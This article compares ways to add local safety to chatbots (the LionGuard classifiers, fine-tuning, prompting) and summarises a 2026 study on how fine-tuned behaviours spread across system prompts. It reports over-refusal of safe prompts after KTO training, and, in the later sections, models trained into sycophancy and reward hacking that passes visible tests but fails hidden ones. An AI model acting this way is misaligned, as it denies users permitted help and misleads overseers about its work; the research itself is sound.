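KTO training on the unsafe prompts alone made the model refuse 30.6% of the safe ones. This is strong evidence that a dataset meant to stop local abuse also needs plenty of harmless local speech. Without it, the model may start refusing people for the way they write, much as detoxification made models worse at handling African American Language.

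The 99% reduction in toxicity given in the abstract doesn't match the measured rate, which fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The true reduction may be larger than 83%. The first LionGuard classified the replies, and the model refused all but 0.4% of the unsafe prompts, so nearly all the replies still labelled toxic must have been refusals. LionGuard may have flagged them because they repeated slurs from the prompts, or by mistake.

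### Choosing between a classifier, retraining and a prompt

| | Separate classifier | Retraining the main model | Changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 26,207 labelled texts for LionGuard 2 | 25,000 prompts with replies for SEA-Lion | Written rules, perhaps a few examples |
| Cost | A minute of training without a GPU, then an extra step for each message | GPU training for each model | No training, but a longer input each time |
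| When a rule changes | Relabel texts and retrain | Rewrite replies and retrain | Edit the prompt |
| When the main model changes | Keep the classifier | Train the new model | Retest the prompt |
| Inspection | Anyone can test it, and each message gets a score | Only by testing replies | Anyone with access can read the rules |

In a pilot on Singlish, LionGuard 2's network took 60 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning LlamaGuard, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took 16 hours on an expensive GPU, even with LoRA. The fine-tuned LlamaGuard scored slightly lower than LionGuard 2 on GovTech's own test (82.1% against 82.9%) and higher on RabakBench (89.8% against 85.8%).

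But the 60 seconds cover only the retraining, and most of the work of changing a rule comes before that. If Singapore added sexual orientation to its protected traits, GovTech would have to edit the labelling prompt, run three language models over the texts again, check a sample and then retrain. If it used a prompted model instead, editing the prompt would be enough to put the new rule into effect, although someone should still test it.

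LionGuard depends on prompts, because language models following written instructions produced its labels. The classifier was trained to reproduce their judgments, which saves money and time for a service with millions of messages. A deployer with few messages could skip the classifier and ask a language model to judge each one.

A separate classifier is most useful when the main model changes often. GovTech's guardrail service, Sentinel, works with any language model. GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* describes a government platform that offers commercial models with Sentinel built in. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports that in 2026 GovTech planned a security layer for AI agents that would check inputs and outputs for offensive language and stay in place when agencies replaced their tools. The classifier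 still depends on its embedding model. LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's embeddings instead of OpenAI's, and switching embeddings requires retraining the classifier. The latest versions in GovTech's *LionGuard 2* collection date from November 2025.

GovTech published LionGuard 2's weights, its labelling prompt and the 2,098 rewritten comments, but withheld the full training data for privacy and copyright reasons. Outsiders can therefore test the classifier and read the definitions used to label its data, but they cannot tell from its 850,000 weights why it blocked a particular message.

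Current chatbots also refuse many harmful local requests without a special filter. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* gives models 50 harmful prompts from RabakBench while they play roles such as career adviser or physics tutor. The models refuse 87% on average. Failing to refuse about one in eight is too many for a public service, but few enough that a deployer should first try adding local rules and examples to the prompt. Where a failure would be serious, a classifier is the better second step. Retraining the main model makes sense mainly when its replies to ordinary users also need to change.

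### A university assistant without test results

Fine-tuning on local documents can look like a complete solution even when nobody has measured whether it works. Alsmadi and Alsobeh (2026), in *TAMUSA-Chat*, describe an assistant for Texas A&M University–San Antonio. An early prototype had invented degree subjects the university does not offer, so they collected 3,847 web pages and 412 documents to ground the assistant in local facts. They turned these into 8,932 questions and answers and used them to fine-tune SmolLM, a very small model with 135 million parameters.

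The design also includes retrieval, in which software finds the three most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval suits the problem better than fine-tuning because the facts change, as a bank's rates do. The paper points out that a degree's entry requirements can depend on the catalogue year and the student's earlier credits.

The abstract describes an empirical analysis of fine-tuning across model sizes, but the paper reports no accuracy, no comparison with the original SmolLM or with retrieval alone, and no safety tests. It leaves benchmarking to future work. The one sample answer, to a question about the requirements for a dual degree, is discouraging. It gives a muddled list of degrees that includes a "Master's in Biology (MBA)" and repeats the question several times.

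The project was careful with its data, screening it for personal information and having subject experts review it, but that doesn't show that the model learned the right answers. Testing the model on a few hundred real student questions, before and after fine-tuning and with and without retrieval, would have shown whether the training was worth doing. GovTech's tests have flaws, but they are detailed enough for others to find them.

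### How narrow training spreads

Retraining a chatbot can change behaviour that the deployer never meant to touch, whereas adding a separate classifier leaves the chatbot's other behaviour alone. Lim and colleagues' best model lost about 3% on general benchmarks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning data can erode safety training. As with Bielik's training on Americans, the ordinary training loss does not penalise damage outside the new examples. A university or bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on harmless questions should therefore test it on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

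Adding a safety rule to the prompt may not undo the harm from fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none.

They mainly asked when a behaviour learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it acts as when no prompt asks for anything else, and that this persona also influences its behaviour in more specific roles. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes what all the roles share, so the behaviour spreads, while a more unusual prompt mostly changes that one role.

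To test this, the team trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins, after a case in which OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and they spread to other personas
- reasoning more briefly about mathematics
- sycophancy, which they measured by how often the model confirmed a user's wrong solution
- reward hacking, here writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones

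They trained a separate model for each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 models in all. For each one they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After Qwen was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a difference, or narrowness, of 16.6 percentage points.

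Before training, the team measured how far each prompt was from the default. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with each prompt, averaged the activations at the last input token, and calculated the cosine distance from the average with no system prompt. Behaviours tended to spread less when the distance was greater, with an average correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The correlation varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues warn that distance predicts which prompts will confine a behaviour more than others, but not how far it will spread.

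They then moved a "playful mentor" prompt closer to the default by training the model to reply under it as it would without a prompt, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they later taught the model reward hacking under the mentor prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of distance. A comparison run aligned two unrelated prompts with each other and barely changed the mentor prompt's distance, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points. Some of the effect may therefore come from the extra training.

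A deployer could use this finding by fine-tuning under its own distinctive system prompt instead of a generic one. That would help an agency that uses one model in several products. It would not protect the product the training was for, because that product runs under the training prompt, where an unwanted behaviour is usually strongest.

Zhao and colleagues' proposed remedy, persona-preserving regularisation, adds a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour:

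loss = task loss + KL(original model's replies ‖ new model's replies), both with no system prompt

With this penalty, Qwen's rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7% in Qwen and from 87.1% to 24.5% in Llama.

In these runs, the training examples directly demonstrated the unwanted behaviour. The team also tried a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, where Qwen learned to cheat on programming problems without being shown how.

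| Under the training prompt | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With a standard KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| With the persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The new penalty removed the cheating almost completely, even under the training prompt. It also seems to have kept more of the improvement than the standard penalty did, though accuracy varied by several points between runs. The method needs access to the training process and extra computation for the second set of replies, so a deployer who only writes prompts can't use it. The four behaviours did not include a loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, so it is still untested whether the penalty would preserve safety training in a product like the university's assistant.
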